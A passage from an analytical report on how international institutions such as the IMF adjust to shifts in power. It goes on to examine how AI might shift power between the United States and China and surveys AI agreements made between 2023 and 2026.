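IMF voting shares, by contrast, can change by fractions of a per cent. Each member has a quota, a sum of money expressed in the IMF's own unit of account, the SDR. According to the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (2026), the quota determines how much a member must contribute, guides how much it can borrow, and accounts for most of its votes. A member has one vote for every 100,000 SDR of quota, plus a small number of basic votes, the same for every member. The American quota of 83 billion SDR brings about 830,000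 votes out of roughly 5 million, or 16.5 per cent. The American share of quotas is slightly higher, at 17.4 per cent, because basic votes favour small members.

The naval ratios of 1922 stayed fixed unless every party agreed to amend them, but the IMF's governors must review quotas at least every five years. A formula adopted in 2008 gives them a starting point. It calculates a weight for each country as

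(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95,

where each term is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of figures at market exchange rates and at purchasing power. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much a country's foreign income and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent helps smaller economies: a country whose weighted sum is 100 times another's gets only about 79 times the weight. Governments then negotiate over how far to follow the formula.

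A change in IMF quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. The consent rule lets a declining state block a cut to its own quota, but its share can still fall if other quotas rise faster. Negotiators can therefore reduce a declining state's influence without cutting its quota.

### The reform of 2010

In December 2010 the governors agreed to double total quotas and distribute the increase unequally. These are the voting shares before and after the reform, in per cent, for the three largest members and the three that lost most:

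| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.7 | 16.5 | −0.2 |
| Japan | 6.2 | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| China | 3.8 | 6.1 | +2.3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Belgium | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Germany | 5.8 | 5.3 | −0.5 |

China moved from sixth place to third. Much of its gain came from Saudi Arabia and western Europe, and the United States gave up very little. Without the United States, the IMF's other members have 83.5 per cent of the vote, 1.5 points short of the 85 per cent needed for major decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* notes that other important decisions need 70 per cent, so the United States cannot block them alone.

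The United States had about a third of the votes when the IMF began. As its share shrank, members raised the majority needed for quota changes from 80 to 85 per cent, in amendments of 1969 and 1978, so the United States kept its veto. If it kept its present quota, the other members would need to increase their votes by about 12 per cent to bring its share down to 15 per cent and end the veto, but the United States could veto that increase.

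The United States also used its position to delay the 2010 reform, which it had helped to negotiate. American law requires Congress to approve a quota change before the government can accept it. Congress did not act until December 2015, and the reform took effect on 26 January 2016. In 2010 China produced about 9 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates and had 3.8 per cent of the votes, a gap of about 5 points. When the reform came into force, China produced about 15 per cent and had 6.1 per cent of the votes, a gap of about 9 points. The reform would have cut the 2010 gap by more than two-fifths if China's share of output had not grown during the delay.

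### The latest quota review

Shares have barely moved since. The fifteenth review ended in 2020 without any increase. The governors approved the sixteenth in December 2023. It raises every quota by 50 per cent, which leaves voting shares unchanged, although many countries had wanted a reallocation, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. Most of the new money replaces loans from members, and the IMF said the increase was meant to maintain its existing lending capacity.

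Even this increase has stalled. It takes effect only when members with 85 per cent of quotas have consented, so the United States alone can hold it up (IMF, 2025). The IMF moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026 (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026)). On 14 October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the administration was still seeking approval from Congress (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026)).

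The seventeenth review is supposed to deal with shares. In April 2026 members endorsed the Diriyah principles as a guide. Under these principles, quotas should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but no single review should change any member's share excessively. Members agree that a new formula is needed but disagree about what is wrong with the old one. At a meeting in Bangkok in October, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for a formula soon, a clear timetable and a meaningful shift in shares, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

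Bessent also accepted in principle that a realignment should follow members' economic weight. But he wants future reviews to depend on whether the IMF needs more money, and he says it has enough, so China could wait a long time for a larger share. On recent data, the 2008 formula would roughly double China's share and bring the United States close to the 15 per cent line, which gives Washington a good reason to delay.

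The principles also call for an open, merit-based choice of managing director. By an unwritten understanding, the job has always gone to a European and the World Bank presidency to an American nominee. *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF's Leadership Selection Process* (Ekeghe, 2026) reports that analysts see the new wording as a breakthrough, though it doesn't bind anyone's vote.

### Lipscy's theory of outside options

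In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy compares institutions to firms in a market to explain why some adjust to shifts in power faster than others. If members can easily get the same service elsewhere, a dissatisfied rising state can threaten to leave, and the others have to offer it better terms. If everyone gains from using a single institution, that threat isn't credible, and the states that benefit from the old terms can refuse to change them.

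Lipscy tested this on the IMF and the World Bank, which lends for development. The two are well suited to comparison because they have nearly the same members, were created at the same conference and weight votes by financial contribution. But their policy areas differ. Almost any government, charity or regional bank can finance a road, whereas a lender in a currency crisis needs huge sums at short notice, information about every major economy, and enough political cover to impose unpopular conditions. Lipscy therefore expected the World Bank to adjust faster, and found that it did.

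Japan's rise illustrates the difference. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but reached second place in the IMF, tied with West Germany, only through a review agreed in 1990. The comparison is limited because it covers only two institutions, and their records are not independent, since the Bank's shares have historically followed IMF quotas. In a later book, Lipscy extended the argument to other organisations, including the League and the UN.

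The theory fits the Security Council fairly well. India could leave the UN, but it could not found another body whose decisions legally bind every state, so its demand for a permanent seat carries no threat. Adjusting to shifts in power does not guarantee that an institution survives. The League of Nations gave Germany and the Soviet Union permanent seats, but Germany later left and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939.

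### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, while Congress was holding up the IMF reform. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain joined in March 2015 and other European governments followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and $100 billion in capital. Major decisions require three-quarters of the votes and China has just over a quarter, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

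The AIIB's founding agreement took effect a week after Congress approved the IMF reform, and American officials had warned that delay would encourage China to build its own institutions. But one may not have caused the other, because the AIIB competes with the World Bank rather than the IMF. It finances infrastructure and is no help to a country that can't pay for its imports next month. By Lipscy's reasoning, China should have found it easiest to create a rival in development lending.

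Attempts to compete with the IMF have gone much worse. Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund in 1997 but dropped the idea after the United States and the IMF opposed it. In 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up a $100 billion pool of emergency reserves. A member can draw only 30 per cent of its allotment without an IMF programme, and no member has used the pool.

Lipscy's theory seems better at predicting where rivals will appear than how many votes a rising state will get. In 2018 the World Bank's members agreed to raise China's voting share from about 4.5 to 5.7 per cent, which looks like the predicted response to competition. But this was less than the 6.1 per cent China already had in the IMF, where it had weaker alternatives.

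China's outside options in crisis lending may also be improving. The economist Sebastian Horn and colleagues counted $240 billion in Chinese rescue loans to 22 countries by 2021, much of it through central-bank swap lines. If such lending becomes a real substitute for IMF loans, the theory predicts that other members will find it harder to put off China's demands.

### Deterrence and American predominance

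A sceptic could say that these institutional details mattered little. Nuclear weapons made war between the great powers too dangerous, so no such war destroyed the Security Council as the Second World War destroyed the League. And the United States stayed so strong that its allies had little choice but to accept its terms at the IMF.

It is hard to dispute that nuclear deterrence helped keep the peace between the great powers, since a nuclear war could easily pass the level of destruction at which Powell's model rules out fighting. The Council deserves little credit for that peace. But deterrence does not explain the Council's form. The founders signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and India has had nuclear weapons for decades without getting a permanent seat. Deterrence also doesn't explain why states stayed. The Soviet Union lost vote after vote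 in the early UN and could have left safely. It boycotted the Council in 1950 over China's seat, and so missed the votes that sent UN forces to defend South Korea. It returned within months, having learned that it had to attend to use its veto.

American predominance is the stronger half of the objection, particularly for the IMF. Japan and West Germany, the fastest-rising large economies before 1990, depended on American troops for their defence, so they had good reason not to push too hard for more influence. The United States still produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, about the same share as in 1980. Although the IMF has outlived the balance of 1944, the United States has been its strongest member throughout.

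The IMF's original purpose was to supervise fixed exchange rates, but American predominance did not protect that system. In August 1971 the United States broke it by refusing to exchange dollars for gold, because foreigners held far more dollars than it had gold to cover. By 1973 the major currencies were floating. The IMF survived because it could take on other work, mainly crisis lending. In 1978 its members amended the rules to permit the floating rates that governments had already adopted.

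Voting rules also seem to affect which institutions the United States stays in. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* notes that the Trump administration withdrew from 66 international bodies but stayed in the IMF, and attributes this largely to American influence there. The comparison is imperfect, since many of the 66 were minor and the IMF is useful to Washington in other ways, as when it lent $20 billion to Argentina in 2025. Still, the same government, with the same power, treated institutions differently depending on how much it could control them. The IMF has made concessions to keep this goodwill. It scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure, and its second-highest official is now Bessent's former chief of staff.

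Neither institution has yet had to cope with a rising state that overtakes the United States. The IMF's founding articles require its head office to be in the country with the largest quota. If China's quota ever became the largest, the IMF would have to move its head office from Washington or change the rule, and changing it takes 85 per cent of the votes.

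## How far and how fast AI could shift power between states

China's share of world output has risen quickly by historical standards since 2010, and the IMF's members are still arguing about how their voting shares should reflect that. Some researchers expect AI to shift power much further within a few years. Others think rivals would catch up before a lead in AI made much difference, or that nuclear weapons would stop the leading state from exploiting it.

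AI could change the balance of power in three ways. A country that automates much of its work could grow faster than its rivals. AI could also help a country build better weapons and break into other countries' computer networks more easily. And if AI systems can do the research that produces better AI, a small lead could grow into a large one, which would strengthen the other two effects.

### The size of the lead today

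The United States has by far the largest share of compute. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different.

The lead in AI model quality is much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026), counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, but puts the best of each only 2.7 per cent apart in performance.

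A gap of 2.7 per cent can mean a lot or very little, depending on the test. A lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, is easier to interpret. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data up to late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

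The more recent figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These figures are a rough guide to China's position, because the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January. The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and eight points is about seven months of progress at that rate, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

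Other evidence also suggests the lag is longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the usual tests also leave out the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

Extra compute does not seem to have produced much of a lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 11 times as much computation as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and a follower benefits from knowing what is possible. Compute matters more once a model exists, because copying the model costs almost nothing but a country needs chips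 to run millions of copies. Epoch's researchers estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

### Faster economic growth

Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI raises growth in the first to 30 per cent a year while the second grows at 3 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is an assumption about what very advanced automation might do, and no large economy has ever sustained growth close to it. After one year the first economy produces 56 per cent of their joint output, and after five years it produces 76 per cent.

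If the second economy adopts the same technology and also grows at 30 per cent, the two economies' shares stop changing, and the first keeps only the advantage it built up during the delay.

| Delay before the second economy also grows at 30 per cent | Share the first economy keeps |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 52% |
| 6 months | 53% |
| 14 months | 57% |
| 5 years | 76% |

In Epoch's data, Chinese models have lagged behind American ones by four to 14 months. If economic growth followed the models with no further delay, even the longest lag would shift the balance by only seven points. The calculation assumes that the follower's growth jumps to 30 per cent as soon as it has an equivalent model, which would require enough chips and power stations, and companies that know how to use the model.

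Those requirements slow the leader down as well. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon points out that a brilliant design still has to become a factory, and that building it takes thousands of small decisions by people with conflicting interests and private information. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but more intelligence does not remove those conflicts. The AI Index offers some support. Caixin Global's report on it cites productivity gains of 14 to 50 per cent, but also a success rate of only about 12 per cent for robots on real-world tasks. Even if a productivity gain of that size spread to the whole economy, it would raise output once, while an economy growing at 30 per cent a year needs a comparable gain every year.

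Slow adoption makes the balance of power depend less on who has the best model in a given month, and the country with the best model might not gain the most. China leads in industrial robots, and a country seven months behind in AI but two years faster at putting it into factories could gain more power overall.

### Cyber and military capability

Software spreads faster than factories, so a lead in cyber capability could both matter and disappear sooner than a lead in economic growth. The most detailed measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The best open-weight model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed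 models released four months earlier.

AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. One attack involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese models were also cheaper to use. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the older American models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well.

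The lag between open-weight and closed models had narrowed, but AISI warned against assuming this would continue. In April 2026 two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded, and nobody knew whether open-weight models would follow at the same speed. Later evidence suggests they have not quite kept up. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 then replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open-weight model, but when the two institutes tested it jointly, they found it far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. Epoch and AISI use different tests,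 so this is only weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

Lags measured from release dates also leave out the effect of restricted access. The developer of a closed model can decide who uses it, watch for misuse and withdraw it, but can't do any of this once a model's weights are public. If a government's companies give it early or exclusive use of the strongest cyber models, its lead is therefore longer than the published figures. But other countries can train their own models, so restricting access extends the lead without making it permanent. The weaker side can also use the models it has to defend itself. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach of its systems.

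None of these tests shows what a model could do to a well-defended state. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders responding to the attack and impose no penalty for setting off alarms.

Fearon expects AI to make conventional weapons deadlier, mostly through better targeting. He cites Azerbaijan's conquest of Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine's resistance to Russia as examples of what early use of drones can do. He guesses that such advances will favour defence, since attackers have to cross open ground under fire. Cyber weapons could also discourage attacks if both sides have them, because neither could be sure that its own systems would work. He sees more danger in a one-sided lead in cyber weapons. A country that could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its enemy's communications could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least until the enemy adapted. He worries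 about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, because missiles already threaten American bases in the western Pacific.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Chinese models have so far trailed the American frontier by less than a year on average. That gap could widen if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. The leader's models would then be better at AI research, so its lead would help it improve faster.

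A leader's advantage in capability can also grow while the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose the follower repeats everything the leader does six months later. The gap in capability stays the same if progress is steady, but it grows if progress accelerates, because the leader gains more capability in each six months than in the last. A government could therefore be wrong to take comfort from a constant lag.

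Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If the first improvement speeds up research enough to produce a second half as large, and the second produces a third half its own size, the whole series adds up to only twice the first. If each improvement leads to one at least as large, nothing in the process itself stops it. AI can therefore be very useful to AI researchers without starting an explosion.

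In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that decisions about AI development already change the competitive balance within weeks or months, and that the pace will increase as AI contributes more to research. He forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Epoch AI's data do not yet show such an acceleration. The top score on its index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, after rising much more slowly before that. According to Interconnects, the gap between closed and open-weight models on that index has stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. If closed models had a runaway lead, the gap should have grown well beyond seven months.

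This evidence is weaker than it looks. Points on the index may not represent equal gains in capability, so a straight line could hide acceleration if later points are harder to gain. Developers may also use their most advanced models internally before anyone else can test them. The index can show that feedback has not produced a runaway lead in public models, but it cannot rule out that one has begun.

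### The growth example in Fearon's inequality

We can use Fearon's model to compare slow growth with a sudden breakthrough by treating each economy's share of joint output as its chance of winning a war. This very crude approach ignores geography, allies, military skill and nuclear weapons, and it assumes that a rich country can turn factories into armies at once. With δ = 0.9 and a war cost of c = 2, as in the earlier example, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than 0.02.

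In the first year, growth raises the leading economy's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.558, so the left side is 0.9 × 0.558 − 0.50 = 0.002. The left side is negative in each of the next four years, and there is no war even though the leader ends up with 76 per cent of output. But if a breakthrough raised the leader's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.95 in a single period, the left side would be 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.355, far above the threshold.

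With costlier wars, the inequality alone becomes misleading. If c = 5, the threshold is 0.05, and the jump still seems to exceed it. But the inequality holds only while the leader's later demand, p₂ + c(1 − δ), is no more than 1, and here it would be 1.45. Comparing the two options directly is safer. An attack in the first period is worth 5 − c, which is 0 here, while the best available peace is worth 1 if the leader can take everything afterwards.

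| Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking | Best peace, gradual growth | Best peace, sudden jump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 1 | War only after the jump |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No war |
| 50 | −45 | 1 | 1 | No war |

In this model, if two states start out evenly matched and the cost of war is above 4, no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile. For a nuclear war, that figure might be around 50. Similarly, under Powell's condition for patient states, in which the declining side makes the offers, a 45-point jump leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 31 per cent of what is at stake.

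Changing either of two assumptions could reverse these results. If the governments are more patient, with δ = 0.99 and c = 20, the score in the first year of ordinary growth is already 0.052, above the threshold of 0.002, so the declining state attacks. A high value of c also assumes that an attack would start a full-scale war. If a government believed that it could wreck a rival's AI programme with a limited strike and get away with it, c would be far lower.

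### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

The jump to 0.95 represents a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that rivals could neither resist nor overturn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also consider such an advantage a real possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites both works for the claim that sole possession of very powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence.

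Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. Against a state that has them, the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to an acceptable level. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming paper by Coates finds the technical conditions for this so demanding that they are unlikely to be met. They cite similar doubts in Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani's *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) and in the collection that contains Fearon's chapter.

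Fearon, who sets out the case in most detail, argues that a state with AGI could escape retaliation only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. If the enemy had 100 weapons and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, at least one weapon would survive 63 per cent of the time. The attacker could not know that the figure was 99 per cent, because it would have no test data.

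The defender can also make the task harder, with or without its own AGI, by adding decoys, choosing routes at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, the great powers could move their missile submarines into large lakes. A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a state that feared one could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

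If Fearon is right, the first of the three routes also loses much of its military importance between nuclear powers. His example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the American population and a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state's ability to defend itself depended largely on its wealth and population. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more about the issue can win even if it is weaker.

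Fearon's argument has gaps, some of which he acknowledges. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, though he doubts this is possible. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed for a while, and that restoring a secure deterrent would bring its own dangers. Countermeasures take years to build and test, so a very rapid breakthrough would leave the defender exposed for longer than a slow one. Aschenbrenner's claim is about speed, but Fearon's replies are mostly about what a defender could do with enough time. Judging by Epoch's index, the defender would have some time, but the index's data come from a period before any machine could do what Aschenbrenner describes.

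Nuclear deterrence also protects fewer states than an AI agreement might include. Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have no nuclear weapons of their own, so they would have to rely on allies or accept the shift. Even between nuclear powers, deterrence protects territory and the survival of the government, but not markets. A state that cannot invade its rival may still gain so much from AI that it would do better outside an agreement than under its limits. AI could easily have a larger effect on what a state gains by walking away than on what it could gain by force.

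### Would a declining state attack?

Even researchers who take powerful AI seriously differ widely in their estimates of the risk of preventive war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a team at the research organisation RAND, led by Zachary Burdette, at the low end. The RAND team's paper is titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025).

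*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as high if the United States races for control of global AI development, or if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. It rates the risk as medium if governments leave development mostly to companies, and low if there is an international halt. These ratings are judgments rather than estimates, and Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. Still, the order of the ratings fits Fearon's model, because a national race for dominance combines a large expected shift in power with an openly stated intention to use that power.

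Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike would be unlikely even if AI improved its chances of success. Leaders could not trust the forecasts of success, and few disputes would seem worth the gamble. He worries more about what could happen once a crisis is under way and each side fears that the other will strike first.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes also support the RAND team's view of a war between the United States and China. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in 2025. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. States have been willing to strike weaker countries to prevent a future shift in power, but they have been much more careful when the target could do them serious harm. A smaller country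 whose data centres worried a great power could therefore be at greater risk of attack than China.

The two camps seem to disagree mostly about the cost and scale of the first attack. An invasion of China or the United States over AI is very hard to imagine, but it is much easier to imagine someone damaging a data centre, perhaps through an untraceable cyberattack, which might or might not escalate.

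### Acting on a mistaken belief

A declining state has to decide what to do before power shifts, so it acts on what it expects and may attack to prevent an advantage that was never possible. Karl Mueller, a co-author of the RAND article, makes this point in Kreps and colleagues by distinguishing what a technology can do from what leaders believe about it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that inspectors later found had ended years before.

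In one of the models in Patell and Guest, a state attacks a rival once it thinks the probability of being dominated by that rival is greater than c/V, where c is what the state would lose by fighting now and V is what it would lose under domination. If domination would be five times as bad as war, a probability above 20 per cent is enough.

To reach that figure, the state would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that its rival is on course to get one, and that the rival would use it to destroy the state's independence. If it gives each a probability of 50 per cent, assuming the ones before it are true, the combined probability is 12.5 per cent, which is too low for it to attack. If it raises each to 60 per cent, the combined probability is about 22 per cent, which is high enough. A few worrying intelligence reports could change its estimates by that much. If leaders expect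 the war to be nuclear, c is close to V and they would need to be nearly certain of all three, so the danger again depends on whether they think a strike would stay limited.

Governments may also misjudge who controls the technology. Most frontier models belong to private companies, but foreign governments may see little difference between an American company and the American state. For example, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated this as a sign of American state power, according to research by Xiao that Patell and Guest cite.

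Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states can only guess at one another's progress, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it encourages developers to cut corners and could convince a state that it must strike before its own deterrent fails. In Fearon's terms, Kreps is worried about private information and Brundage partly about the commitment problem. A faster race would shorten the period of guessing, but power would also shift more each year. Openness would reduce the guessing without worsening the commitment problem, unless it showed a government that its rival was about to pull ahead.

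## AI agreements of 2023–2026 and the balance they assume

Governments have signed several joint texts about AI since 2023, but few of these contain a promise that would be costly to keep.

| Arrangement | Founding parties | What they agreed to do | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Study the risks of advanced AI and keep meeting | No legal duty to end |
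| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | Early signatories include the United States, Britain and the European Union | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | About three months' notice |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain | Promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No legal duty to end |
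| UN scientific panel and dialogue, August 2025 | The UN General Assembly | Publish assessments and hold a yearly meeting | States can ignore both |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The United States and China | Exchange views and report AI incidents to each other | No published terms |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The US president and six companies | Adopt internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary |

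At Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China both signed a statement that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Fifteen months later in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a much vaguer one. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical detail and did not properly address national security. The balance of power had changed little between the two summits, but the United States had a new government.

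The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the only treaty in the table. It binds only states that have ratified it, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and gives each party some choice in how it deals with private companies. It therefore leaves out most of the uses of AI that could change the balance of power, so even a state that doubled its military strength with AI would have no more reason to leave than before.

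The UN panel has 40 members and an advisory role limited to non-military AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States against. President Donald Trump repeated the objection in November, telling Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports.

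### The US–China dialogue

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. After he met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, reproduces both announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The Americans called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese called it the AI Dialogue. A few days later, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so in official American usage "super intelligence" now covers AI in general.

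Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that before the channel could work, both governments would need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents to share. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

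Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

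The new understanding is also less solid, because no written statement from the talks includes it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the account in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi saying only that AI should always remain under human control. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Yet on the day of the meeting, the United States, China and Russia issued a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

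Both governments expect to do well in the competition. At a press conference after the trip, Trump said that the United States was first and China second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a restriction China opposed. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, the United States does not want to give up its lead, and China does not want to make that lead permanent.

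### What a power shift could test

The understanding on military AI seems the most exposed to a power shift. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. Requiring a human to approve each major action slows decisions down. While both sides' systems are unreliable, that delay does little harm and may prevent a disaster. If one side developed a system that it trusted to fight without supervision, it would give up a military advantage by keeping its promise of human approval, and its rival would have no obvious way to check whether it did so.

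An alert sent through the incident channel reveals something about the sender's systems, and a country with a growing secret lead has more to hide. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If it failed, the line would probably stay open, but the two sides would stop using it to report serious incidents.

### Companies as founding parties

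On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and other press reports, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

In an agreement of this kind, the founding parties' strength consists of models, chips, staff and money. That strength can change within months, and a party can disappear if a competitor buys it. The signatories work in the same industry but have different interests, since Nvidia mostly sells chips to companies that build models. A new company that overtakes the signatories has no obligations under the accord.

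Companies do have one advantage over states, because a higher authority can bind them. Congress could make the accord law for every developer in the United States, including new ones. A company that feared being overtaken while being careful would then have less reason to break its promise first. A legislature can thus solve what Fearon calls a commitment problem, which the companies cannot solve among themselves.

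That solution works only within a country's borders. Company pledges have occasionally included firms from both countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined 15 other companies in promising not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below published thresholds. But an American law would not bind Zhipu's work in China. A binding agreement that covered that work would need the American and Chinese governments as founding parties, and much of the strength each government brought to the negotiations would belong to its companies.

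### A draft treaty against superintelligence

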